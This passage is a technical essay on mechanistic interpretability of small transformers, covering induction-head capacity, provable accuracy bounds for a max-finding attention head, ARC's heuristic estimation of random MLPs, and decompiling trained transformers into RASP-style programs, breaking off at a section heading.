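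In principle, two dimensions are enough to match identical tokens. If all 50,000 tokens sit at equal distances around a circle, and queries and keys use the same points, every query has its largest dot product with its own key. But if that dot product is 1, the next largest is smaller by only about 8 billionths, a difference too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers to record at that size.

With 64 dimensions, a vector of length 1 has a much higher dot product with itself than with other vectors of length 1, even if their directions are random. Its dot product with itself is 1, and the table gives the highest dot product it typically has with any of a set of other random vectors of that length.

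| Number of other tokens | 32 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a text like Roger's) | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 2,048 (a full context in Elhage and colleagues' models) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 50,000 (the whole vocabulary) | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Matching is easier than copying because it only has to separate A from the other tokens in the text, while copying has to make B stand out from the whole vocabulary. Even so, the margin for copying is large. Suppose a head with 64 dimensions raises the logit of B by 20 and changes the other logits only through those tokens' random overlaps with B. The softmax then gives B odds of about 400 to 1 against all 50,000 other tokens combined. If the head raises B's logit by only 12, the odds are about even. The size of the vocabulary matters little, because the highest random overlap grows very slowly with the number of tokens.

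Perfect copying, however, is impossible. It would need a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose rank equals the number of tokens, but the copying table's rank is at most the head dimension r, which is much smaller. For any table of rank at most r, the sum of the diagonal is at most √r times the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If each of n diagonal entries is 1, the squared entries must add up to at least n²/r, so the average squared entry off the diagonal must be at least about 1/r. With r = 64, raising each token's own logit by 1 must change the others by a root-mean-square amount of at least about 0.125.

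Random directions already reach this limit, so training cannot reduce the average leakage. It can affect which tokens receive the leakage, and similar tokens could plausibly receive more of it. This fits Roger's finding that B's neighbours gain probability. But Roger chose the neighbours because their vectors in W_U are similar to B's, and a head that pushes the residual stream along B's vector will also raise the logits of tokens with similar vectors. The neighbours would therefore gain some probability even if the head carried B without leakage.

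The second requirement becomes hard when a head carries several things at once. The position of B also holds a copy of A and the results of other heads, and W_V compresses them all into the same 64 dimensions. If three unrelated components as strong as B pass through W_V, the highest-scoring wrong token will typically score about as high as B. A head can avoid this if W_V ignores the subspaces that hold the other components, but those subspaces use up dimensions of the residual stream. The limit Roger identified is therefore real, but it depends more on how much a vector holds at once than on the size of the vocabulary.

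Theoretical work on associative memory studies the same kind of interference. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) treats the matrices of an induction head as memories that store pairs of vectors. Its analysis requires a dimension large enough that random token vectors are nearly perpendicular. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2025), Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that the number of pairs such a memory can hold grows in proportion to its number of parameters. A head in GPT-2 small has 98,304 parameters in W_V and W_O, or about two per token, which would leave little capacity to spare if it had to store an unrelated partner for every token.

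Copying is a special case that needs no stored pairs. GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for input and output. If W_V projects these vectors onto 64 random directions and W_O is its transpose, the head copies every token about as well as the table suggests, including tokens that did not appear in its training data.

### What trained induction heads use

Besides lack of space, the equations can fail because a trained head may use more information than they include. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this in a model with two attention layers of eight heads each. The researchers paired every text with a second, unrelated text and fed the second text to the parts of the model that a proposed description treats as irrelevant. If the description is right, the model's predictions should not get worse.

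They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to be useful. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received only the unrelated text. The table shows how much of this gap each description recovers, for the queries, keys and values separately and for all three together. Each description adds to the one in the row above.

| Description | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
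|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minimal account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Includes the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| For queries, three heads attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The minimal account recovers only 35 per cent, so it describes these heads poorly. Most of what it omits is in the queries, and part of that is still consistent with the induction rule. Several first-layer heads attend largely to the current token or to earlier copies of it, so the query contains transformed versions of A as well as A itself. The equations leave out these versions, which carry no information beyond the identity of A.

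The gain from including the last three tokens is a real departure from the rule. It suggests that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens match, as in "X A B … X A", than when only A does. Such a head can work even if A is poorly compressed, because a false match on two tokens is less likely than a false match on one. In Roger's sequences, the tokens before the two A's are random, so he measures induction when the head has the least information to match on.

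The previous-token head also has exceptions. For example, it often skips an apostrophe, so at the end of "I've" it attends to "I". Including a crude rule for such cases raised the total from 86 to 89 per cent. Keeping the previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the current token intact gave 91 per cent, but that description is less specific about what those heads do.

A model can also spread induction over several heads, which gives it more dimensions for copying than any one head has. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to label images from examples in its input. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction. The model reached about 98 per cent accuracy with only the strongest of these heads switched on, and about the same with only the other seven. Three first-layer previous-token heads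 fed the induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. The task used only five labels, so the model did not need the extra heads for more dimensions. It also learned the task when trained with any single second-layer head, but more slowly.

In larger models, the rule is incomplete because it does not determine which token to copy when A has appeared several times with different successors. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, select the successor in different ways. Some tend to copy the latest one and some the earliest, while others use the tokens before A to select it. Heads can also match tokens that are not identical, as in a head that performs induction on rhymes.

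*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or their meanings rather than exact tokens and works alongside the token-copying heads. When the researchers switched off the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model began to paraphrase passages that it would otherwise have repeated word for word, for example replacing "cases" with "times". The model depends on the token-copying heads to repeat nonsense strings, because these have no meaning to copy.

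## Proving how well a small head finds the largest number

The tests on induction heads measured how much of a model's behaviour a description recovers on a sample of text. A proof can cover every possible input, but it needs a much simpler model. Gross and colleagues chose a task that a single head can do, finding the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 trained models.

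### A head that attends to large numbers

Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the model should output the largest. Every number is one token. The model has one layer with one attention head, and no MLP, biases or layer normalization. Its width and head dimension are both 32. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starts, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the 16.8 million possible ones. The models average 99.92 per cent accuracy over all possible sequences.

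Only the prediction at the last position counts, so the last number always supplies the query. As in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, three tables largely determine the output: the score table, the copying table and the direct path, which is the last number's effect on the logits that bypasses the head. The position vectors add two smaller tables.

Any table is a sum of rank-one pieces. In each piece, an entry is the product of a number for the query, a number for the key and an overall strength, called the singular value. The largest singular value of the score table is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so one piece accounts for nearly all of the table. In that piece, all 64 query numbers are nearly equal, and the key numbers rise steadily from token 0 to token 63. So whatever the last number is, larger numbers get higher scores. Each step up adds about 1.24 to the score (after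 the division by √d_head), which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4.

The head then copies what it attends to. For numbers above about 6, the largest entry in a number's row of the copying table is the number's own, which exceeds the others by about 22 on average. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. The direct path and the position terms are small. When Gross and colleagues set the position part of the scores to zero, the average accuracy was 0.9993 instead of 0.9992.

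The description is "attend to the largest number and copy it". The hard cases are near ties. If a sequence contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 receives 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) ≈ 0.53 of the attention and the 49s share the other 0.47. With a typical copying gap of 22, the 50 leads by only about 1.5 logits. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, so the model's answer for such a sequence can depend on details the description leaves out.

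### A proof as a worst case

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, for any model with this architecture. Gross and colleagues wrote the argument once for each strategy and ran the program on every trained model. Since the argument is short, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

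The program would still return a valid bound if the description of the head were wrong, but the bound would probably be very low. The prover uses the description only to decide which details are safe to treat crudely.

Gross and colleagues use the term pessimal ablation for setting whatever a description leaves out to its worst possible values. Suppose each attention score may differ from its described value by up to 0.3 in either direction. For the sequence with one 50 and three 49s, the worst case is that the 50 scores 0.3 lower than described and the 49s score 0.3 higher. The 50's advantage over each 49 then shrinks from 1.24 to 0.64, and its share of attention falls from 0.53 to 0.39. The proof can no longer show that the model gets this sequence right, even if it does.

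The theorems treat the trained models as computing with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every result. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to cover the difference but leave this to future work.

### From all sequences to pure ones

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, operations. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length for which this proof was feasible.

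Their cubic proof checks far fewer cases. It relies on what they call pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other that is smaller than the largest. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, for example, the largest number is 50 and the last is 7. If the model is right on 12, 50, 12, 7 and on 31, 50, 31, 7, then it must also be right on the original sequence.

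To see why, leave out the position terms for now and consider one wrong answer. Let m(j) be the amount by which the wrong answer would lead the correct one if the head gave all its attention to the number j, with the direct path included. The wrong answer's actual lead is the average of m over the four positions, weighted by attention. Every attention weight is exp(score) divided by the same positive total, so the lead has the same sign as

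Σ_i exp(score_i) m(j_i)

where j_i is the number at position i. Each position now contributes its own term, which doesn't depend on the other smaller numbers. Suppose 31 contributes more than 12. Replacing the 12 with a second 31 can then only raise the sum. If the wrong answer still loses, it also loses in the original sequence. The same argument works for every wrong answer, though the more harmful number may differ from one to the next, which is why the proof checks both pure sequences.

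The position terms make the order of the numbers matter slightly, so the proof assumes the worst order. There are 87,360 combinations of a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number, and the program checks each with every possible number of copies. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 0.953. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly sequences that the model gets right but the proof can't certify.

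The saving grows with sequence length because the number of combinations stays the same. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

### Cheaper proofs

The number of cases in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For slower growth, a proof cannot involve checking the largest, last and third number together. Gross and colleagues built 100 sub-cubic strategies that avoid this in different ways.

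All of these proofs use the fact that attention falls off quickly below the largest number. Each one sets a gap g and groups all numbers at least g below the largest. From this group it takes the number that draws the most attention away and the number that does the most damage when copied, even if they are different numbers. If the model would still be right in this combined worst case, it is right on every sequence whose smaller numbers are all in the group. The proof counts sequences with a number closer to the largest as failures.

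This excludes many sequences, because near ties are common. The share of sequences in which every smaller number is at least g below the largest is about ((65 − g)/64)⁴, which is 94 per cent for a gap of 2 but only 72 per cent for a gap of 6. The proofs can use a different gap for each combination of largest and last number, so these percentages only show roughly how many sequences are lost.

A second source of loss comes from bounding two quantities separately when they depend on a common variable. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can consider only two variables at a time. In this model, x could be the largest number, y a possible answer and z the last number, with f coming from the copying table and g from the direct path. The obvious bound adds the minimum of f to the minimum of g, but these minima may occur at different values of y, even though y must have the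 same value in both terms.

The mean-plus-difference trick avoids most of this. It moves the average of g over z into the first term:

min (f + g) ≥ min over x, y of [f(x, y) + mean_z g(y, z)] + min over y, z of [g(y, z) − mean_z g(y, z)]

For example, let f be 10 for one answer and 0 for another, and let g be 0 for the first answer and 10 for the second, plus or minus 0.5 depending on z. The true minimum of the sum is 9.5. Adding the separate minima gives −0.5, while the trick gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The trick works well when g hardly depends on z, and the direct path hardly depends on the last number. It raised the average bound of the sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

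Because the score table is simple, other strategies can avoid computing all its entries. They find its one or two strongest rank-one pieces directly from the smaller matrices that generate it, and bound the rest. The accompanying table lists the main types of proof, with the average bound over the 151 models. Its last column is explained below.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
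|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean-plus-difference trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank score table | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank score table and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Score table never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Neither score table nor direct path multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

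The computation needed for the proofs in the lower rows grows more slowly with model size, but at 64 tokens and width 32 the savings are negligible. All of these proofs also still multiply out the copying table in full. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with less computation, and they connect this with a gap in their understanding of how the head copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions.

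Some bounds were too loose to be useful. A proof that approximated the direct path by its strongest pieces, with no further tricks, certified an accuracy of about 3.4 in a million, or 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. This matches the number of sequences that repeat a single number the head can copy.

### Grading an explanation by its proof

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof relies on understanding by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the free numbers still needed to specify the model's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the output comes from the tables described above. The three main tables together have 12,288 entries, which account for most of the proof's 2¹⁴ dimensions.

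Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. But the number of unexplained dimensions does not measure how much information is left in the model. By this count, the cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than the whole model contains. The model has only 8,320 weights, and those three tables have more entries than that because they pass through 32 dimensions and their entries are not independent.

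The bound gives some indication of how faithful an explanation is. The score table is closer to rank one in some of the 151 models than in others, and proofs that rely on a rank-one table give better bounds for those models, as expected. For the simplest proofs of this type, the ratio of the two largest singular values explains about 41 per cent of the variation in the bound. The proofs have the same length in every model, so the difference comes from how well the explanation fits.

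The opposite holds across different types of proof, where those that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this by compression. A proof that replaces the full score table with the description "larger numbers get more attention" is shorter, but it discards the small departures from that rule, so its bound has to allow for the worst case. A loose bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is brief. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart when the proofs have equal length.

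Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insight into the model. The proofs mainly show how much of the model's accuracy a plausible description can account for. Most interpretability researchers would probably accept "attend to the largest number and copy it" as an explanation of these heads, yet the proofs that make the fullest use of it certify well under three quarters of the model's accuracy.

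### Small errors that multiply

The proofs that take the least compute overestimate the error in approximating the score table, and this problem is likely to be worse in larger models. The table is a product of four matrices: the token vectors, W_Q, W_K and the token vectors again. Each is a rank-one matrix plus a small remainder, and the product of the four rank-one parts approximates the table with only a tiny error. But a proof that never multiplies out the table can't compute that error, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which the remainders reinforce one another at every step.

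A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Each entry in the product of two matrices of width 32 is a sum of 32 terms. If each term is randomly 1 or −1, most of them cancel and the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 in size, but it can be as large as 32. A chain of four matrices has three such sums, so a typical entry is about 181 and the worst case is 32,768, which is 181 times larger. Gross and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their models, where the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

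They recovered part of the loss with what they call the max row-diff trick. Since softmax ignores a constant added to every score, only differences within a row of the score table matter. For a row vector a and a matrix B, the largest difference between two entries of aB is at most

Σ_k |a_k| × (largest difference between two entries in row k of B)

This can be applied repeatedly along a chain of matrices, and it takes little compute because it examines each row of B only once. It kept the bounds near 0.3 for the proofs that use the least compute. But because it takes absolute values, positive and negative terms can't cancel, so the bound still grows much faster than the real error.

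Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. In a one-layer model, an easy remedy is to multiply the matrices and look at the result. In a deeper model, the inputs of later heads vary with the text, so there is no single table to compute. Looking for a better explanation may not help either, because if the remainders are effectively random, there may be no short account of why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks.

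Later work on proofs has turned to models with an MLP. A standard test case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier explanations of such models either left out the MLP or described it only by running it on every input. Such a description is like the brute-force proof because it is as large as the behaviour it describes. The paper instead aims for a compressed explanation, in which the MLP performs numerical integration.

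### Typical cases in place of worst cases

One response is to give up certainty and estimate the combined size of the remainders, assuming that they are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the calculation above, this gives 181, which is about right for random signs, instead of the worst case of 32,768. Gross and colleagues suggest this as a way forward. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that also funded their study.

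ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. Like a proof, it is a formal object whose steps one can check, but its conclusion is a best estimate that further arguments can revise. The main attraction, according to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), is that a complex property of a large model may have a short heuristic argument even when it has no short proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that the explanation of a network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, since an algorithm would read it rather than a person. A heuristic argument therefore may not give a short, readable rule, and it doesn't prove a bound.

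ARC compares the accuracy of its estimates with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the combined probability is one in 10¹⁸. Finding this by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. However, if the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate could be far too low. ARC conjectures that any such coincidence has a structural cause that can be described in an explanation, and much of its programme depends on this conjecture.

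ARC's stronger conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimate of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time, given a suitable explanation no longer than about the size of the network. The estimate must be "mechanistic", meaning that it must be derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

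### Results by 2026

The clearest success so far is with networks whose weights are entirely random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such MLPs over random inputs without running them. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out approximate statistics for each layer in turn. The simplest version tracks only averages, and better ones add the correlations between pairs of neurons, then among three or four. Correlations among many neurons are usually small in a wide random network, so leaving them out adds little error.

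For networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most correlations did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed depth and a suitable type of activation function, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. So theorems can be proved about typical-case reasoning too, but these concern the average error over random networks and don't guarantee the accuracy of the estimate for any particular one.

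The method did especially well on rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, its error was below 30 per cent for outputs with a probability of about one in 570,000, which would usually not appear in that many samples.

This addresses the obstacle that stopped the Max-of-K proofs that needed the least compute, since it shows that one can follow random errors through several layers without assuming the worst case. But the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and a trained head also has structure, such as the rank-one pattern in the score table. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to follow a network through training and update the explanation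 as structure appears, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

There was little progress on that step by mid-2026. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into a better estimate. The researcher also mentioned transformers as a possible extension of the MLP work. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director estimated about a 10 per cent chance that the organisation would achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI. The director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

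ARC has also published *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of very small models, as a challenge. It contains transformers and recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC acknowledges earlier attempts at full understanding, including work on modular addition and its generalization to group operations, but still describes the field as far from fully understanding these models. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The Max-of-4 model has 260 times as many, and although its main mechanism can be described in one sentence, that sentence does not explain all of its accuracy.

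## Translating small trained transformers into programs

Gross and colleagues had to work out for themselves that their head attends to the largest number before they could use that description in a proof. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, derive the description from the weights. They rewrite a whole trained transformer as a program that computes the same thing, then delete as much of the program as they can. They do this for ordinary small transformers, whereas Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, changed the architecture to make the program easier to extract.

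### A language with attention built in

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once. It moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares every query position with every key position and marks each pair true or false. Aggregate then averages some quantity over the positions marked true. Other operations change each position separately, as an MLP does.

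For the word "hey", select(indices, indices, <) marks, for each position, all the positions before it. Aggregating the numbers 1, 2 and 3 over these marks gives 0 for the first letter, which has nothing before it, 1 for the second, and 1.5 for the third, the average of 1 and 2. To reverse a word, a program selects, for each position, the position equally far from the other end, then aggregates the letters.

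*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can test interpretability methods on the resulting models because they already know the algorithm each one implements. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used the compiler to generate many pairs of weights and programs, and trained a second network on them as a step towards recovering programs from weights. But the compiler lays out the weights to mirror the program, and nothing in ordinary training favors that layout.

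A model's behaviour alone does not reveal its program either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes six RASP algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. A transformer built from any of the six is at least 96 per cent accurate, so one has to look inside a model to find out which algorithm it uses.

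### A head as four tables

Huang and colleagues call their dialect D-RASP, for Decompiled RASP. Its select operation produces numerical scores instead of true or false, and its aggregate operation uses softmax, as real heads do.

Every program starts with two variables. At position i, the variable "token" is a_i, the list with a single 1 at the entry for the token there. The variable "pos" is a similar list p_i for the position number. In a model like GPT-2, the residual vector entering the first layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector:

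x_i = W_E a_i + W_P p_i

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, and W_P holds the position vectors. Substituting this into the query-key form, and leaving out the constant √d_head, gives

score(t, i) = a_t^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) a_i + a_t^T (W_E^T W_QK W_P) p_i + p_t^T (W_P^T W_QK W_E) a_i + p_t^T (W_P^T W_QK W_P) p_i

These are the four terms of O'Desky's expansion. Each bracket is a fixed table. Each list contains a single 1, so each term looks up one entry in its table. The program has one select line for each table, and softmax acts on the sum of the four terms.

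The head's output splits in the same way:

output(t) = W_OV W_E Σ_i weight(t, i) a_i + W_OV W_P Σ_i weight(t, i) p_i

The first sum records how much attention each token in the vocabulary received, and the second records the same for each position. If a head attends equally to the four letters "o b r o", the first sum is 0.5 for "o" and 0.25 each for "b" and "r". These sums become two new variables. The program multiplies the matrices in front of the sums into the tables of any later steps that use these variables.

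In the next layer, the residual stream is again a sum of matrices times variables, so the same expansion works. With one first-layer head and no MLP, a second-layer head can read four variables on each side, which gives 16 tables. One of them is W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E, the matching table of the ideal induction rule. Huang and colleagues repeat this step layer by layer to prove that any GPT-2-style transformer with linear layer normalization has a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input. The proof also shows how to compute the program from the weights.

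The program calls the original MLPs as functions, because an MLP is not linear and its output does not split into separate terms. The theorem therefore does not explain the MLPs. The translation is an exact algebraic rewriting and, like others of this kind, it may be far too large to read.

### Making layer normalization linear

Layer normalization divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, and this step cannot be folded into fixed tables. The theorem assumes that dividing by a constant instead has a negligible effect on the model's output.

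Some evidence suggests that language models can do without the division. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the only language models previously available without layer normalization were tiny, and describes how to remove it from GPT-2 by further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, then removed it from every GPT-2 model. The loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next token fell by about 3 per cent on average.

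However, further training changes the other weights, so these results describe models that are similar to the originals but not identical. Huang and colleagues fit only the constants and leave the trained weights unchanged. This works for some of their models but not others, and it causes most of the failures described below.

### Why depth matters and width does not

The number of lines in a translated program depends on how many layers and heads the model has, but not on its width. All matrices with a side as long as the width are multiplied together, leaving tables whose size depends on the vocabulary and the maximum input length. Huang and colleagues extracted essentially the same program from a model of width 16 that finds the more common of two bits and a model of width 256 that finds the most frequent letter. Earlier translations of transformers into formal logic usually needed a separate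 formula for each dimension of the residual stream. But tables over tokens are practical only when there are few tokens. These experiments used at most about 150, while a vocabulary of 50,000 would again require the table with 2.5 billion entries.

Adding layers lengthens the program much more, because each variable stands for one path through the model, such as "token, through head 2 of layer 1, through head 4 of layer 3". With four heads per layer, each existing path can continue through one of the four heads or bypass them all, and then go through the MLP or bypass it, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The number of select lines grows a hundredfold, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. Huang and colleagues' formula for program length gives the following counts.

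| Layers with four heads each | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

These counts assume that each MLP can be split into MLPs with one input each, an approximation that worked for most models. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the same formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines.

### Cutting the program down

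Huang and colleagues shorten the program without first writing out all sixteen million lines. They start by pruning connections between whole components, such as "head 2 of layer 1 feeds the queries of head 4 in layer 3". Removing one connection removes all the lines that depend on it. They then expand what remains into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune the separate tables in each head's score.

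Each connection has a gate, and training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the pruned model's predictions close to the original's. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant that is the same for every text and position, so it carries no information about the input. If the replaced signal was on the query side of an attention score, the score may still depend on the key. The head then gives certain keys higher scores whatever the current token is.

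Next, Huang and colleagues try to replace the remaining tables with simple ones from a small library, called primitives. One primitive gives a high score when key and query are equal, another when the key is one position before the query, and another when the key is the marker that starts the text. Primitives for MLPs include one that keeps only the largest entry of a list. In the finished programs, primitives account for 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the operations that produce logits, and 19 per cent of the MLPs. The method simplifies the other tables by pushing their entries towards zero and whole numbers. A finished program is often a few lines of code with tables attached, and a person has to interpret those tables from heat maps.

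Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program's top prediction agrees with the model's at every position that counts. A decompilation succeeds if some program reaches 90 per cent, and they keep the shortest one that does. They say they chose this threshold by common sense. It is fairly strict for long outputs. If mistakes are independent, matching 90 per cent of 100-token outputs allows only about one mistake per thousand tokens. But match accuracy compares only the top predicted tokens and ignores the rest of the predictions.

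Match accuracy is also measured on random samples, which can miss rare failures. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies code extracted from transformers with a specially constrained architecture, and reports counterexamples even for programs that scored 100 per cent on a sampled test. A program that agrees with its model on 90 per cent of samples could have more of these undetected failures.

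Two of the printed programs also fall below the threshold after the final simplifications. A program for three interleaved majority votes drops from 92 to 80 per cent, and one for counting drops from 94 to 86 per cent. For both tasks, a model with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above 90 per cent.

### A program that copies a string

One of the models learned to copy a list of distinct numbers. It has two layers with one head each and a width of 64. Its input is a start marker, the list and a separator, and it should output the list followed by an end marker. Every table in its seven-line program is a primitive except a constant list of logits in line 6.

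Suppose the list is 1, 3, 4, 2 and the model has already repeated 1 and 3. The table, which simplifies the notation slightly, shows how the program finds the next number.

| Line | Instruction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, k==q−1) | Every position selects the one before it |
| 2 | a1 = aggregate(s1, token) | Every position stores the previous token, so the original 4 stores "3" |
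| 3 | s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, k==q) | The current token is 3, so this selects the position that stores "3" |
| 4 | a2 = aggregate(s2, token) | The token at that position is 4 |
| 5 | logits1 = project(a2, inp==out) | The logit of 4 rises |
| 6 | logits2 = constant | The end marker gets a small advantage |
| 7 | prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2) | The program predicts 4 |

Lines 1 and 2 are a previous-token head, and lines 3 and 4 are an induction head. Special rules for the markers handle the start and the end. At the separator, line 3 selects the position that stores the start marker, which is the first number in the list. After the last number, line 3 selects the separator, because it followed that number in the input. Line 5 ignores markers, so no number's logit rises, and the constant in line 6 makes the program predict the end marker.

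If the list contained 3 twice, line 3 would select two positions, and a2 would be a mixture of two successors. The program is therefore specific to lists without repeats.

The same diagonal lines were visible, with more noise, when Huang and colleagues only rounded the learned tables, so the primitives did not create this pattern. They report that the finished program has 100 per cent accuracy and a 94 per cent match with the model. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the model itself copies over 99 per cent of lists correctly and must agree with the program whenever both are right.

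A related task allows repeated numbers as long as no pair of neighbours occurs twice, so the model has to match two tokens instead of one. Two checkpoints from the same training run translated into different programs. At step 3,300, a head added the score for matching the current token to the score for matching the previous token. In the final model, an MLP first combined the current token and the two before it into a single entry, and the head compared these entries. Both checkpoints were almost perfectly accurate, so a model's internal algorithm can change with little change in its behaviour.

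### Which models have short programs

The reason to expect short programs comes from work on length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) is a source of the conjecture that transformers generalize in this way on tasks with short RASP programs. This is intuitive because a rule such as "look one position back" applies at any length, while a rule learned only for position 37 doesn't apply at position 120. *Born a Transformer* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) notes that transformers can in principle express every copying task it considers, but that theory predicts better length generalization when the tokens are unique. Neither kind of result shows that trained models contain the short programs.

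Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and copying without repeats, at least one model generalized, and they extracted a program for each. No model generalized on copying with repeats, on addition, or on deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and none of these yielded a program.

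The largest reduction was for the task of finding the most frequent letter. The translation of a one-layer model had 56 lines and that of a four-layer model had 16,201,616, but both reduced to the same three-line program. It averages all the tokens with equal weight, turns the frequencies into logits, and applies softmax. Ten one-layer models trained from different random starts had seven different patterns of surviving connections but gave the same program, because a program does not record which head performs each operation.

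The other test used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as brackets that are properly closed and nested at most four deep. Each model had to predict at each step which symbols could come next. Decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14 models that generalized and for none of the three that did not. Three of the nine resulting programs contain no heads, so they provide no evidence about attention. One of these three is a constant, for a language in which every string consists only of 1s.

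### Whether a failure is a finding

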